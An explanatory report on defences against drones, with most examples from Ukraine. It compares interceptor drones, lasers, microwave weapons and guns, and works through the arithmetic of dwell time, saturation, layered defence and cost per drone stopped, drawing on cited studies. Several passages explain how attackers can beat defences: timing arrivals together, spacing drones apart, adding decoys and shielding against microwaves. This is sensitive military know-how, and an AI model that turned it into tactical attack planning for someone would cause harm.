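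Terzi and Khomovska describe Ukraine's rule as using the least expensive weapon that can do the job, so guns and interceptor drones handle most drones and missiles are kept for those they can't reach. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that jet-powered drones threaten this arrangement more than they threaten the missile batteries. Each one that outruns the interceptor drones either hits something or uses up a missile. Ukraine needs those missiles for other threats, above all ballistic missiles, and Terzi and Khomovska say only Patriot has proved consistently effective against these. Kullab and Yurchuk reported in *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Associated Press, 1 October 2026) that Ukraine was running low on interceptor missiles.

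No single weapon has replaced them. Mukhina's *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (2026) describes a mix of aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H* reports that Ukraine is adding more of all three. None of these accounts reports how many jet drones the interceptors alone bring down, which would best show whether the cheap defence has caught up.

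### Autonomy on both sides

Self-guidance helps an interceptor most in the last seconds of the chase, when a pilot has the least time to react. Merops has a semi-autonomous mode for this, and the Ukrainian Octopus-100 uses thermal imaging and image recognition to lock onto its target. Manufacturers told the Associated Press that they are training AI to help guide the chase.

Software that locks on to the target also makes the interceptor harder to jam, because it can finish the attack without the control link, as terminal guidance does for an FPV drone. Terzi and Khomovska list loss of that link among the main reasons why crews have to launch again. The software could also let one person supervise several interceptors instead of flying one at a time, which matters if jets require four times as many crews. Butterworth-Hayes reports that in a demonstration, Airbus's Bird of Prey drone searched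 for, detected and classified an attack drone by itself, then fired a small missile at it.

Targets are easier to recognise against the sky than on a city street, because there are fewer other objects to confuse them with. The objects most likely to be mistaken for targets are friendly drones and, outside Ukraine's closed airspace, civil aircraft, so people disagree about whether a person should approve each shot.

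Attackers gain from autonomy too, though so far Russia's best-documented methods of evasion rely on human operators. Some Shaheds carry rear-facing cameras that show an approaching interceptor, and a modem that lets an operator steer away from it. The modem link gives defenders a signal to detect and jam. Onboard software that used the camera images to steer the drone away would not need that link, but there is no public evidence that Russia has fielded such software.

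Autonomous navigation has probably helped Russia more, because a jet drone that steers by its own camera doesn't have to circle over Kyiv trying to regain a lost signal, as jammed ones did this autumn. Russian drones can also shoot back at the aircraft that hunt them. In December 2025 and January 2026, Ukrainian intelligence described Gerans armed with air-to-air missiles.

### Outside Ukraine

When war with Iran began in 2026, the United States and the Gulf states weren't ready for large numbers of Shaheds, and some got through. Ukraine sent specialists with interceptor drones to help defend the Gulf states, and the US sent Merops. Demand for interceptors rose quickly around the world. None of the governments involved seems to have published how many drones the interceptors stopped, so the evidence that interceptors work at scale still comes from Ukraine.

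Some of Ukraine's success may not transfer to the Gulf. Ukrainian crews get warning from thousands of microphones spread across hundreds of kilometres of land. A drone crossing the Gulf flies over water, where microphones can't be mounted on phone masts, so coastal defenders may have to rely on radar or aircraft to find it. Ukraine partly addresses this problem off its own coast by launching interceptors from Magura drone boats in the Black Sea. The Gulf also has busy civil airports, so crews there have to launch quickly without endangering airliners.

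NATO members have begun buying interceptor drones before facing attacks on this scale. Romania announced in January 2026 that it would buy Merops. Ukraine's figures make the purchase easy to justify against propeller-driven Shaheds. But Merops is too slow to chase jet-powered drones, so buyers who expect those will also need something faster, enough radar to launch early, and missiles for the drones that still get past.

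## Can lasers and microwaves stop many drones at once?

Guns, interceptor drones and missiles use up ammunition. Lasers and microwave weapons run on electricity, so a crew can keep firing as long as the generator and the cooling keep working. A laser heats one spot on one drone at a time, whereas a microwave weapon sends radio energy into a cone of sky and can disable every drone inside it at once.

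### How a laser brings down a drone

A high-energy laser focuses a beam of light, usually infrared, onto a patch of the drone a few centimetres wide until it burns through the airframe or overheats the parts inside. The time this takes is called the dwell time. In *Ukrainian Blysk Laser System Shoots Down Geran Jet-Powered Drone*, Safronov (2026) reports the manufacturer's dwell times for Blysk, a Ukrainian laser, as a fraction of a second for a small FPV drone and several seconds for the fuselage of a Shahed-type drone. The patch starts to cool if the beam slips off, so accurate tracking matters as much as power.

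Dwell time rises steeply with distance because the beam spreads. At twice the distance, the same power covers four times the area. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine deploys experimental laser air defense system in Kyiv*, compares Blysk (4 kilowatts, range up to 1 km) with Israel's Iron Beam (100 kilowatts, range up to 10 km). With the same dwell time and mirror size, 25 times the power extends the range only fivefold, to 5 km. To reach 10 km, Iron Beam needs either a mirror twice as wide as Blysk's, which focuses the light more tightly, or a dwell time four times as long.

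Fog, rain, snow and dust weaken a laser beam before it reaches the drone. If haze removes half of the light in each kilometre, a quarter is left after 2 km and about a thousandth after 10 km, so more power adds little range. Cloud and fog over Kyiv reportedly kept the Blysk laser from engaging drones effectively for much of November (Heins, 2026, *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered drone for first time*). An attacker can wait for such weather, though it also blinds drones that navigate by camera.

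Power and cooling limit how long a laser can fire. If a third of the electricity becomes light, a 100-kilowatt beam draws 300 kilowatts and leaves 200 kilowatts of heat in the machine. That requires a large generator and cooling system, and if the cooling falls behind, the crew has to stop firing until it catches up. A 4-kilowatt laser needs only about 12 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply.

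### How many drones can one laser stop?

The answer is roughly the time the drones spend in range divided by the time the laser spends on each:

drones stopped = time in range ÷ (dwell time + time to re-aim)

Suppose a laser must stay on each drone for 3 seconds and takes 1 second to re-aim. Drones that cross 2 km of its range at 50 metres a second, about the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, are in range for 40 seconds, so the laser can stop about ten of them.

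Drones spend 2 km within reach of a laser with a 1 km range only if they fly directly over it and out the other side. If the laser stands beside the building it protects, it can hit them only during the last kilometre of their approach. The table uses the same dwell and re-aiming times for both cases.

| Drones | Path within range | Time in range | Drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven, 50 m/s | 2 km, passing over the laser | 40 seconds | 10 |
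| Propeller-driven, 50 m/s | 1 km, flying at the laser | 20 seconds | 5 |
| Geran-4, 500 km/h | 2 km, passing over the laser | 14 seconds | 3 |
| Geran-4, 500 km/h | 1 km, flying at the laser | 7 seconds | 2 at most |

Even these figures are optimistic for jets, because a disabled drone keeps moving forward as it falls. A fall from 200 metres takes over six seconds, ignoring air resistance and any lift from the wings. In that time a Shahed travels about 330 metres and a Geran-4 nearly 900. A laser with a range of 1 km therefore has to stand some way out from the target, on the side the drones come from, or a jet it disables may still crash into the target.

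How closely the drones follow one another matters more than their total number. At four seconds each, a laser can handle 15 drones a minute for as long as its power and cooling last. Kryzhanivska cites an estimate by the analyst Ivan Luzghin that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. That is one every 45 minutes on average, which a single laser could handle if they all came within its range. But a laser with a range of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, and Kyiv covers about 840. Protecting the whole city would take at least 270 lasers, so a weapon like Blysk is better suited to protecting a smaller site, such as a power station.

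### Lasers in combat

On 25 November 2026 Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, announced that the Blysk laser had shot down a jet-powered Geran drone while protecting an infrastructure site. Its maker, Carmine Sky, had deployed it in Kyiv earlier that month. Cazalet (2026), in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*, concludes from video of the shootdown that the drone was almost certainly a Geran-4. The video makes this better evidence than most claims about lasers. For example, Ukraine's drone commander announced an earlier laser, Tryzub, in December 2024 and later said that lasers were hitting some objects, but published no footage.

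One drone is very little evidence. The reports don't give the distance, the weather, the dwell time or the number of failed attempts. Beskrestnov said testing was continuing and it was too early to talk about serial production.

Israel has the largest combat total. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use* reports that lasers shot down around 40 Hezbollah drones in the autumn of 2024. Israel released no footage at the time, but Rafael, the manufacturer, published a video of an interception the following May. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many drones the lasers fired at. The reported interceptions suggest that lasers can work repeatedly in combat, at least against small numbers of drones.

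Israel has been slow to build on that result. In September 2025 the defence ministry declared Iron Beam operational and promised batteries across the country within months. The air force said on 1 May 2026 that it had used the laser less in the war with Iran because it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reports that a senior defence official said in August that the military had received only one system, which was not yet operational. In November, sources told the Jerusalem Post that Israel was making strong progress on more systems.

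The United States has acknowledged using lasers against drones in the Middle East (Cook, 2026, *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*), but there seems to be no public count.

Britain has only test results so far. The Ministry of Defence said in November 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones capable of 650 km/h in trials off Scotland, which would make it relevant to jets. The laser's range is classified. That month the ministry gave MBDA, the manufacturer, a £316 million contract to put DragonFire on warships from 2027. Kommersant's *Британия вдвое сократила заказ на лазерное оружие для ВМС* (2026) ("Britain halves its order for naval laser weapons"), citing The Telegraph, reports that Britain has since cut the order from four systems to two and delayed them until at least 2028 because it is short of money. *Britain abandons laser anti-drone contest for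 now over flaws* (Allison, 2026) reports that Britain also dropped a contest for an army laser to defeat drone swarms, two days before final bids were due, because of flaws in how it judged the bids. Neither report gives the lasers' performance as a reason.

### How a microwave weapon works

Most defences, like lasers, "can take out one target at a time," Stacie Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense in *US counter-drone defenses ‘insufficient’ as China scales up unmanned capabilities*. She sees microwaves as the last line of defence, able to bring down a group of drones at once after other weapons have thinned it out.

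A microwave weapon sends out strong pulses of radio energy. The wiring and circuit boards inside a drone pick up the pulses much as an antenna would, and the resulting voltages disrupt the electronics or burn them out. A jammer only interferes with a receiver, so it can't affect a drone that doesn't rely on radio signals. Microwaves can disable any drone whose circuits absorb enough energy, including one controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

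The power comes in bursts. An Indian prototype sends pulses of 450 megawatts, each lasting 20 billionths of a second, up to 500 times a second. Each pulse carries only 9 joules, so the average power at the top rate is about 4.5 kilowatts, close to Blysk's. Epirus says its Leonidas, the best-known American system, uses longer pulses from solid-state transmitters.

A microwave beam's strength, like a jammer's, falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. Engineers can also double the range by halving the angle of the cone, but it then covers only a quarter as much sky. A 10-degree cone is about 175 metres wide at 1 km and 44 metres wide at 250 metres, so drones that get close are less likely to be in the cone together.

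A microwave weapon can also be flown close to the drones. A transmitter's beam is 400 times as intense at 50 metres as at 1 km, so a small transmitter may be enough. Lockheed Martin says its MORFIUS X-Rotor, a reusable drone carrying a microwave weapon, can disable more than 50 drones in one mission, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough*. The company plans more tests.

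### What the microwave tests show

The published results come from test ranges, and two of the four below leave out the distance.

| Weapon | Source of the figure | Drones disabled | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonidas, Indiana, August 2025 | Epirus | 61 of 61, including 49 at once | Not published |
| US Army prototype based on Leonidas, New Mexico, June 2026 | Press report of a military demonstration | 12 of 12, in one group | Not published |
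| British truck-mounted radio-wave weapon, trials reported in April 2025 | Ministry of Defence | More than 100 over the whole series | Up to 1 km |
| Indian prototype, early 2026 | Government developers | Small quadcopters, number not published | Up to 1 km |

Scoles's *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* describes the New Mexico demonstration, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attended. All 12 drones fell when the crew fired. Hegseth also used a laser called LOCUST to defeat a single drone.

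A perfect score is weaker evidence when the tester chooses the drones, the distance and the formation. Pettyjohn and Campbell criticise the Pentagon for testing prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones and for "low-fidelity tests of electromagnetic weapons", which they say create false confidence. They still judge microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. None of the results in the table is clearly for a drone as large as a Shahed. A winged drone like the Shahed may glide on towards its target after its motor stops, whereas a quadcopter drops almost immediately.

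Chinese companies sell microwave weapons too. The arms exporter Norinco markets a series called Hurricane, and the state missile maker CASIC showed its FK-4000 at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. Neither seems to have published trial results that outsiders can check. There seems to be no public count of drones downed in combat by any country's microwave weapons.

The United States is buying some of these weapons anyway. The Army received its first prototype of Leonidas, a microwave weapon, in 2023, and Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System* reported in August 2026 that the Marines had ordered a vehicle-mounted version. *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) describes a trial programme that will assess the performance and costs of Leonidas and three lasers at American bases. The trial could produce better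 evidence than demonstrations do.

### What a shot costs and what the weapon costs

Carmine Sky's technical director, Ruslan Dumbadze, says a shot from the Blysk laser costs $1 to $20, according to 24 Kanal's *Что видно и слышно при работе украинского боевого лазера "Блыск"* (2026) ("What you see and hear when Ukraine's Blysk laser fires"). Electricity can be only a tiny part of that, because a 4-kilowatt beam that fires for 3 seconds at one-third efficiency uses about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, worth less than a cent. The company hasn't explained what else the figure includes or disclosed the price of the laser.

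DragonFire gives a better idea of a laser's total cost. If the £316 million contract, worth about $414 million, covered the original four systems, each cost about $104 million. To match interceptor drones at $7,500 per drone stopped, each laser would have to stop about 14,000 drones. That is more than Russia launched at all of Ukraine in March and April 2026, if April was like March. Against missiles at $1 million each, the laser would pay for itself after about 100 drones. A laser makes more sense at sea, because warships can carry only a limited number of missiles. Later systems should also be cheaper, because the first contract probably includes much of the work of fitting a new weapon to a ship.

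A cheap laser can also be expensive per drone stopped if few drones come near it. Blysk belongs to a programme in which Ukrainian companies defend their own sites. About 100 companies have joined and half have active units, and together they had shot down just over 60 targets by mid-October, according to Laichter. That is little more than one per active company. At that rate, a $100,000 laser (an illustrative price) would cost about $80,000 per drone stopped, more than twice the price of a Shahed. It could still be worth buying if the drone it stopped would otherwise have hit a transformer.

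### What autonomy changes

Lasers and microwaves, like guns and nets, work as well on a self-guided drone as on a piloted one. A more capable onboard computer may give microwaves one more part to disrupt.

Shielding is a more direct threat to microwave weapons, and it does not depend on autonomy. A shield that lets in only a hundredth of the energy cuts the weapon's range to a tenth, for example from 1 km to 100 metres. Shielding adds weight and cost, which matter more on a $350 FPV drone than on a Geran. Complete shielding is also difficult because cameras, motors and antennas all need openings or wires. An autonomous drone without a radio link needs one fewer antenna, which may make it slightly easier to shield.

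Spacing drones apart makes microwaves less effective too. Twelve drones within 100 metres of one another fit inside a 10-degree beam at 1 km, but if they fly 500 metres apart, each pulse reaches only one. An antenna that steers its beam electronically can still change direction in much less time than a laser takes to burn through an airframe. At one second per direction, it could cover 20 directions while propeller-driven drones fly the last kilometre. With one drone in each direction, that is four times as many as the laser in the earlier example could stop. Against jets, it would have time for about seven directions.

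Attackers can plan that spacing before take-off, so an ordinary salvo can use it. A true swarm could also close gaps after losses and time its arrival from several sides.

### Aircraft, satellites and friendly electronics

A laser beam that misses the drone keeps going. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection fired the LOCUST laser near Fort Bliss in Texas at an object it took for a hostile drone, which may have been a party balloon. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport, Scoles reports. Two weeks later the US military used a laser to shoot down a suspicious object in Texas that turned out to be one of the border agency's own drones. The laser worked, but its operators had misidentified the target.

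The Pentagon and the aviation agency then tested a laser together in New Mexico, and the agency found minimal risk to civil airspace. That finding doesn't cover microwave weapons. An airliner cruising 10 km away receives a hundredth of the intensity that a drone receives at 1 km, but one on its landing approach may pass much closer. Ukraine avoids this problem because its airspace is closed to civil flights, but an airport under threat would face it every few minutes.

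Anti-drone lasers are more likely to blind satellites temporarily than to damage them. Suppose a 100-kilowatt laser with a mirror 30 cm wide focuses on a drone 10 km away and misses. By the time the beam reaches a satellite at 500 km, it is about 15 metres wide and weaker than sunlight. It won't burn anything, but it could dazzle a camera pointed at the laser. The US military's Laser Clearinghouse checks planned firings against satellite orbits.

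Microwaves affect friendly electronics as readily as hostile ones, and Epirus advertises that Leonidas works on more than drones. Radios, vehicles, sensors and the defender's own aircraft are all at risk if they are in the beam. This is a serious drawback for Ukraine, where interceptor drones account for about 70% of the drones stopped. A microwave weapon fired during a chase could bring down the interceptor along with its target, whereas a laser crew could aim at only the attacking drone.

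## What happens to these defences when many drones arrive together?

Jammers, nets and microwaves can affect several drones at once, but guns, interceptor drones and lasers mostly deal with them one at a time. A crew that rarely misses a single drone can therefore still fail against a group. An attacker can exploit this with the same drones by having more of them arrive within the same minute or two.

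### How a defence saturates

Suppose a gun can fire at drones along 5 km of their path, needs 10 seconds to aim, fire and check the result, and hits 70% of the time. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km/h covers the 5 km in 100 seconds, and a Geran-4 at 500 km/h covers it in 36.

| 30 drones arrive | Engagements the gun has time for | Drones stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven, all together | 10 in total | 7 |
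| Propeller-driven, one a minute | up to 6 at each drone | nearly 30 |
| Geran-4, all together | 3 in total | 2 |
| Geran-4, one a minute | up to 3 at each drone | 29 |

The top two rows have the same drones and gun but different timing. Timing matters because a gun that can fire six times at one drone has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing every time.

Stopping all 30 drones takes about 43 engagements on average (30 ÷ 0.7). That requires five guns against propeller-driven drones or 15 against jets, if no two guns fire at the same drone. All the guns have to reach the same stretch of sky, so guns on the other side of the city don't help.

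The people operating the weapons can also limit a defence. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a US Army brigade that defended eight bases in the Middle East from October 2023. Its crews had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone. They did all of it by hand, with radar software that could require 14 menus and clicks before an interceptor fired. Crews at al-Asad airbase in Iraq nonetheless stopped 39 drones in a row. But most attacks involved one or two drones, and the largest was five Shahed-136s that arrived 15 minutes apart, so we can infer little from the crews' success about how they would have handled five at once.

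Software can help by choosing targets better. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 50 drones attacking three protected zones behind four guns. When the guns followed a hand-written rule for choosing targets, the drones did 52% of the damage they could have done. When software trained by trial and error chose the targets, the figure fell to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth. The simulated drones flew fixed paths and included no decoys, so choosing targets in a real attack would probably be harder.

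### Why layers multiply, and when they don't

In a layered defence, a drone has to get past several weapons in turn. If each layer works independently of the others, the drone's chances multiply:

chance of getting through = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

where each p is the share of drones that a layer stops. Take four layers with illustrative figures: radio jamming stops 50%, satellite jamming 50%, interceptor drones 70% and guns 40%. Out of 100 drones that depend on both signals, 4.5 get through on average, although no single layer is especially good.

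If 100 drones navigate and aim by camera, the two jamming layers stop none of them. The interceptors and guns work as well as before, but 18 drones get through, four times as many. To get back to 4.5, the defender would have to raise the interceptors' success rate from 70% to 90% and the guns' from 40% to 55%.

The main problem with counting layers of defence is that some may not work against autonomous drones. In *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the most complete defence for a military base combines four radars with 32 units that can stop a drone: 12 fixed radio jammers, 16 handheld jammers and four interceptor systems. CBO says that radio systems are ineffective against drones without a radio link, so only the four interceptor systems would work against an autonomous drone. The base would then be no better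 defended than under one of CBO's cheaper options, which has just the radars and interceptors.

Layers can share other weaknesses. Fog, for example, hampers lasers, gun crews and interceptor pilots at once. Every layer also depends on somebody recognising the threat. In January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers and injured 40 at Tower 22, an outpost on Jordan's border with Syria. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, the official investigation found that radar had detected the drone, but the crew dismissed the signal as too distant, too slow, or possibly birds or trash.

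Multiplying percentages also fails to account for saturation, because a layer stops a fixed share of drones only while it can engage them all. Suppose a defence has 20 interceptors ready, each with a 70% chance of success, backed by the gun from the earlier example. The interceptors stop 14 drones and the gun stops seven. If 30 drones arrive together, nine get through, and if 60 arrive, 39 get through. Doubling the attack more than quadruples the number that get through because the defence has no capacity left to engage the extra 30.

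### What the mass raids show

Moscow has reported the largest raids of the war so far. Its defence ministry said it intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night before 16 November 2026, passing the previous high of 1,254 on 29 October (EconoTimes, *Russia Reports Record 1,336 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight*, 2026). CBS News' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026) cites a Russian claim of 1,246 for a night in late November.

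These figures count drones shot down, but the headline of ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) gives the November figure as the number launched. Without a separate figure for launches, nobody can calculate what share got through. The headline of ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) reports only that some got through.

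A national total is also a poor measure of saturation. Russia's ministry reported the 1,336 interceptions across 16 regions, an average of about 84 each. Over an eight-hour night that is roughly ten an hour per region, which a well-equipped defence could handle if the drones arrived at an even rate. They surely didn't, but the published figures don't show how many reached any one place in the same few minutes.

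Ukraine publishes both launches and interceptions, which makes its figures more useful. On the night of 13 November, Russia sent 117 drones, 63 of them jets, and Ukraine shot down or suppressed 80, according to UNN's *рф атакувала Україну 117 дронами* (2026) ("Russia attacked Ukraine with 117 drones"). That is 68%. On 24 February Ukraine had stopped 111 of 133, or 83%. The smaller raid did better, and the likely reason is speed. The monthly figures point the same way:

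| Month of 2026 | Drones launched | Drones stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, before jets arrived in large numbers | 6,462 | 5,833 | 629 (10%) |
| October, when more than half were jets | 6,473 | 4,859 | 1,614 (25%) |

Russia launched almost the same number of drones in both months, but Ukraine failed to stop two and a half times as many in the second. Ukrainian offices may have counted slightly differently each time, and some of the drones they didn't stop flew off course or carried no warhead. Still, the comparison fits the arithmetic for a gun, in which cutting the time available has much the same effect as sending more drones.

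Decoys make saturation cheaper. In Anokhin's figures for December 2025, 17% of all drones and 28% of armed ones scored hits. If only armed drones scored hits, about 61% were armed and 39% were decoys. With that mix, 18 of the 30 drones that arrive together are armed. A gun that can't tell them apart from decoys stops seven drones, about four of them armed, and 14 armed drones get through. Without the decoys, the gun would have stopped seven of the 18 armed drones, and 11 would have got through. If the drones came one a minute, the decoys would add to the cost of ammunition but make almost no other difference.

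### What it costs to stop a drone

The table compares defences by the cost of ammunition or material per drone stopped. It optimistically assumes that every missile and rocket hits, and it excludes the cost of radars, crews and launchers.

| Defence | Cost per drone stopped | Attacking drone | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, $3,000, 40% success | $7,500 | $35,000 | 0.2 |
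| APKWS, a laser-guided rocket fired by US jets | just under $40,000 | $35,000 | about 1.1 |
| Coyote interceptor | $100,000 | $35,000 | 2.9 |
| Air-to-air missile, upper price | $1 million | $35,000 | 29 |
| Patriot missile | $3 million | $35,000 | 86 |
| US Navy missiles in the Red Sea, average | over $4 million | $35,000 | over 110 |
| Kherson's road nets, lowest estimate | $900 | $350 | 2.6 |

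The Red Sea row comes from the American defence of shipping against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls part of Yemen. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the Navy fired 240 missiles costing over a billion dollars in all. Many were aimed at Houthi missiles rather than drones, so the ratio overstates what the Navy spent on stopping drones.

Jammers and lasers don't fit in the table because they use no ammunition. Their cost per drone depends almost entirely on how many drones come within reach. The same is true of the defence of the American base in the CBO study. The full system would cost $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support, and the equipment would last four to five years. That is a little over $20 million a year, so the base would have to stop about 600 drones worth $35,000 apiece every year before its defence cost less than the attack. No base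 in the United States faces anything like that many drones, so the spending makes sense only as insurance.

#### Counting the damage prevented

Navy leaders say that the price comparison is secondary when ships and sailors are at risk. Their point has a simple form. Stopping a drone is worth the money when

cost per drone stopped < share of drones that are armed × chance of a hit × value of what would be lost

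Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of hitting a transformer if nobody stops it, and a hit would cost $10 million in repairs and lost power. If 40% of the drones are decoys, stopping one is worth $3 million on average (0.6 × 0.5 × $10 million), so a Patriot missile roughly breaks even despite a cost-exchange ratio of 86. If the target is instead a warehouse worth $200,000, stopping the drone is worth $60,000, which is far more than an interceptor drone costs but far less than a Patriot costs.

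Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the damage that drone defences have prevented. CBO says that even comparing the price of drones with the price of defeating them was outside the scope of its study. Some losses, such as lives, can't be priced. A drone attack on an operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 killed six American service members, according to the Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones*.

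The value of the target doesn't settle whether to fire, however, because a missile used today won't be available tomorrow. Navy Secretary John Phelan called American stockpiles "dangerously low" after the Red Sea campaign, and Pettyjohn and Campbell think the Houthis were trying to exhaust the defenders until an attack got through. A country that can't replace its missiles should therefore value each one by its worth in the next raid, which may be far above its price.

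The order in which a defender uses its layers greatly affects the cost. The Navy fires its longest-range weapon first, and usually launches about two missiles at each incoming one. Ukraine uses gun crews and interceptor drones before its best missiles. Against 100 drones, firing a $3 million missile at each would cost $300 million. If $3,000 interceptors stopped 70 of them first, the cost would fall to about $90 million, nearly all of it for the remaining 30. But this order is riskier because it gives the missile crews less time. If each missile has a 70% chance of hitting, firing two at once gives a 91% chance of a hit. Firing one, checking, and firing again only if it missed gives the same 91% with an average of 1.3 missiles, but takes time that a saturated crew doesn't have. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that the Navy should consider keeping its scarcest missiles for the most dangerous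 threats, and say the idea needs more analysis.

Sources disagree on whether the United States has since solved the cost problem. Admiral Brad Cooper said during the 2026 war with Iran that American forces had "flipped the cost curve in many ways", but in the Washington Examiner quotation he was describing cheap American attack drones that make Iran use expensive weapons. Those drones improve the overall balance of spending but don't make an Iranian drone any cheaper to stop. *Counter-UAS*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, says the cost problem is worse than ever.

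### The Taiwan exercise

Saturation is harder to prevent when a force spreads out. For their CNAS study, Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, when both sides had used up their best long-range missiles. Three teams of American planners each placed defences and then faced the same scripted Chinese attacks. They had radars, jammers, guns and interceptors, and a few lasers and microwave weapons.

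One scenario put US Marines on Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles. The attacks grew from three groups of six long-range drones, two minutes apart, to an autonomous swarm of about 220 FPV drones launched from drone boats. The island was small enough for the defences to cover one another, and the Marines had ample defences against the first two attacks. The other scenario put American fighters at air bases about 100 miles apart on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Most anti-drone weapons reach only a few miles, so each base needed its own full set, and there weren't enough for all of them.

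CBO similarly finds that protecting 100 bases costs about $7.4 billion, 100 times as much as protecting one, because the bases can't help defend each other.

Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that defences which engage drones one by one will eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim in time. They also expect most drone strikes to pin American forces down rather than destroy them. Their exercise was for planning only, so nobody played the Chinese side and the attacks didn't adapt to what the planners did. The exercise is good evidence that dispersed bases would lack equipment, but it can't show how many drones would get through.

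### Models of swarms fighting swarms

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates one swarm of armed drones defending against another. The attackers fly towards a target and dodge defenders that come close, while the defenders fly towards the centre of the attacking group. Each drone fires at its nearest enemy, with a chance of success that falls with distance.

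In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons and destroyed all of them, then the target. The attackers' only advantage was that they dodged, which left the defenders chasing them from behind.

Across many runs, Clark and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the number of defenders divided by an "effective" number of attackers:

effective attackers ≈ 5 × e^(−1.8 × defenders' range ÷ attackers' range) × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

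The exponent of 0.6 means that doubling the defenders' rate of fire cuts the effective size of the attack by only about a third, whereas doubling the number of defenders is equivalent to halving it. Range matters more than rate of fire. The paper compares two defending drones against 50 attackers. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but reaches only two-thirds as far, and the other matches them on both. The paper's rule is that a defender needs about twice the effective number of attackers, which means 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-range ones. The longer-range drone is the better buy if it costs no more than about 1.2 times as much.

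The formula fails when the defenders' range is too short. Below a critical range, the attacking swarm behaves as if it were 10 to 100 times larger, whatever the attackers' own range. Clark and colleagues think this critical range depends on the distance at which the attackers begin to dodge. A defender that can't reach that far rarely gets a good shot.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. At twice the effective number, about a fifth of the attackers still survive on the curve fitted to the results, and the model counts even one survivor as a failed defence. The flight model hasn't been checked against real drones. Most of Ukraine's interceptors also destroy themselves on their targets, whereas the simulated defenders keep firing. The lesson about range may still apply, because some Shaheds carry rear-facing cameras and can steer away from an interceptor. A weapon that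 works from several metres away should therefore do better than one that has to touch its target.

Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, study where a city should station its defending drones. They treat the city as a network of places with different values. The defender commits to a partly random plan, and the attacker then picks the best response. Their algorithm divides the city into neighbourhoods, works out a duel between one attacker and one defender in each, and uses the results to share out the defending drones. On maps of 80 real cities, the algorithm protected more value than simpler rules.

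The model's assumptions favour the defender. The defender knows how many drones are coming, how far they can fly and how many strikes each can make. It also learns each attacker's position after that drone's first strike, and a defender that meets an attacker always destroys it. Knowing the position helps against a bomber drone that drops several munitions, but a one-way attack drone such as a Shahed doesn't survive its first strike. Against Shaheds, then, the useful part of the work is the initial placement of defenders.

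### Does more spending favour the attacker or the defender?

Both sides in Ukraine keep building more drones and more defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the effects often don't cancel out, even if both grow at the same rate. Growth tends to help the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at high levels.

Their clearest case is an army guarding a border. With few soldiers on each side, the defender leaves gaps, and a larger attacking army can push more people through them. As both armies grow, the defender eventually mans every section as densely as the ground allows. From then on the attacker has no gap to exploit. For the pattern to appear, it is enough that four things hold:

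- A fully covered point is safe.
- With enough money, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less money, some points stay exposed.
- The attacker succeeds overall if it succeeds somewhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Missile attacks on a ship don't fit, because the defender can hardly fill the sky with interceptors that never miss or collide. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula:

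expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If there are two interceptors per missile, each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and every surviving missile hits the ship, 100 missiles score nine hits on average and 1,000 score 90. The same share gets through in both cases, but a ship that might survive nine hits won't survive 90.

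They thought it "plausible but far from certain" that drone swarms would follow the border pattern instead. Defending drones might fill the air around a target by coordinating closely, hovering in place and destroying several attackers in turn. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they also warn that people have often failed to foresee such shifts, as they did before the First World War.

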